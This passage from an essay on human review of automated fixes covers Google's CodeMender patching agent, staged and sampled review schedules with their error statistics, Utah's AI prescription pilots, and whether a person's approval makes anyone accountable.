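Even so, a dependency update has an advantage over a patch a model has just written, because the update's publisher has already released it and, after a few days, other people have been running it.

### Google's CodeMender

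CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, writes new patches for security holes, and a person has to approve each one. It contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. According to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

Google still required human approval when it offered CodeMender to customers in July 2026. The agent tests its patches and a model judges whether existing features still work, then developers review and approve each patch before it enters the repository (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* advertises an end to "manual verification and patching", but according to its FAQ, the agent never applies a patch to the shared code on its own. In November, Google also added human checks on the agent's local file changes and commands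 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*).

A vulnerability stays open while its patch waits for approval. A Google product director quoted in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* said developing, testing and approving a patch can take 20 to 70 days. He didn't say how much of that time was spent on approval, so we can't tell how much time skipping review would save.

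The best argument for Google's rule is that a bad security patch can go unnoticed. A developer who knows a patch is bad can revert it in minutes, but a vulnerable program may work normally until somebody attacks it. If the patch merely fails to fix the vulnerability, the program is no less secure than before, but the team may stop looking for a real fix. A patch that adds a new vulnerability does more harm because it makes the program less secure.

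| System | Applied without individual review | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| SapFix | Nothing | Every fix |
| Renovate's default | Nothing | Every update, unless the team has another tool merge it |
| University of Cambridge's default | Minor and patch updates | Major updates |
| nemunai.re | Updates within an allowed range of versions that pass the tests | Major updates and those that fail the tests |
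| CodeMender | Nothing | Every patch |

### Reducing review in stages

A team can reduce review of one type of repair gradually. At first, a reviewer approves every repair before the program applies it. Once these repairs have a good enough record, the program applies them immediately and the reviewer reads them all afterward, within a week for example. This doesn't save review time, but correct fixes take effect sooner. Wrong ones can stay in place for up to a week, so the changes have to be easy to undo. Later, the reviewer reads only a random sample. At 1,000 repairs a month and 15 minutes each, reading a tenth of them instead of all of them cuts review from 250 hours a month to 25.

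Utah is using a similar schedule for medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the details:

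| Stage | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These targets suit a low-risk treatment. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too uncertain for a dangerous drug. The agreement rate may also make the AI look better than it is, because physicians who see its prescription first may be inclined to accept it.

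The first stage can take months. Under Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic can handle renewals of existing prescriptions. After about three months, a medical practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

A schedule also needs a rule for returning to closer review. Lund describes conditions for moving forward in the acne pilot, but none for going back. In the Doctronic pilot, the state can end the whole arrangement at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A team that applies automated repairs could use a milder rule and set it before getting used to the time it saves by reviewing less.

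Suppose the team tolerates an error rate of 1%, reads 100 random repairs out of 1,000 each month, and returns to full review if at least 3 are wrong. If the true rate is 1%, the team will have a false alarm in about 8% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the team has an 88% chance of returning to full review after one month, or 68% if the auditor catches only 70% of the wrong repairs. By then about 50 wrong repairs have gone live, so the team also needs a list of what the program changed. It also makes sense to return to full review after a single serious failure, or when a new model replaces the one whose record justified checking only a sample.

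### Does approval make anyone responsible?

A person's approval can hide who made a decision. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide on its own, but a physician will still be listed as the prescriber. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems. But health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

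Approving patches can become a formality in the same way. A maintainer who approves 200 patches in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is rarely enough to tell whether an unfamiliar patch is correct. If one fails, the people who built the repair program can still point out that she approved it.

Reading patches is one way maintainers keep up with their own code. A .NET reviewer closed a faulty pull request because he realized that the old behavior was deliberate. DataFusion's maintainers decided that they needed a general design instead of a series of special-case fixes. Both problems would have been harder to spot if nobody had read the individual changes.

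*SapFix* (Marginean, Bader and colleagues, 2019) describes another way to keep a person involved. Developers may prefer to "clone-and-own" a proposed fix, which means copying it and treating it as their own work. A developer who does this has a good reason to understand the fix, because colleagues will come to her if it breaks.

A team can name an owner for each type of repair that is applied without individual review. The owner chooses the checks, reads a monthly sample of these repairs and can bring back full review. This makes her responsible for a rule she had time to think about, instead of hundreds of patches she barely read. She will still know less about the code than someone who read every change, so it helps if her sample includes extra repairs from the parts of the system that few people understand.
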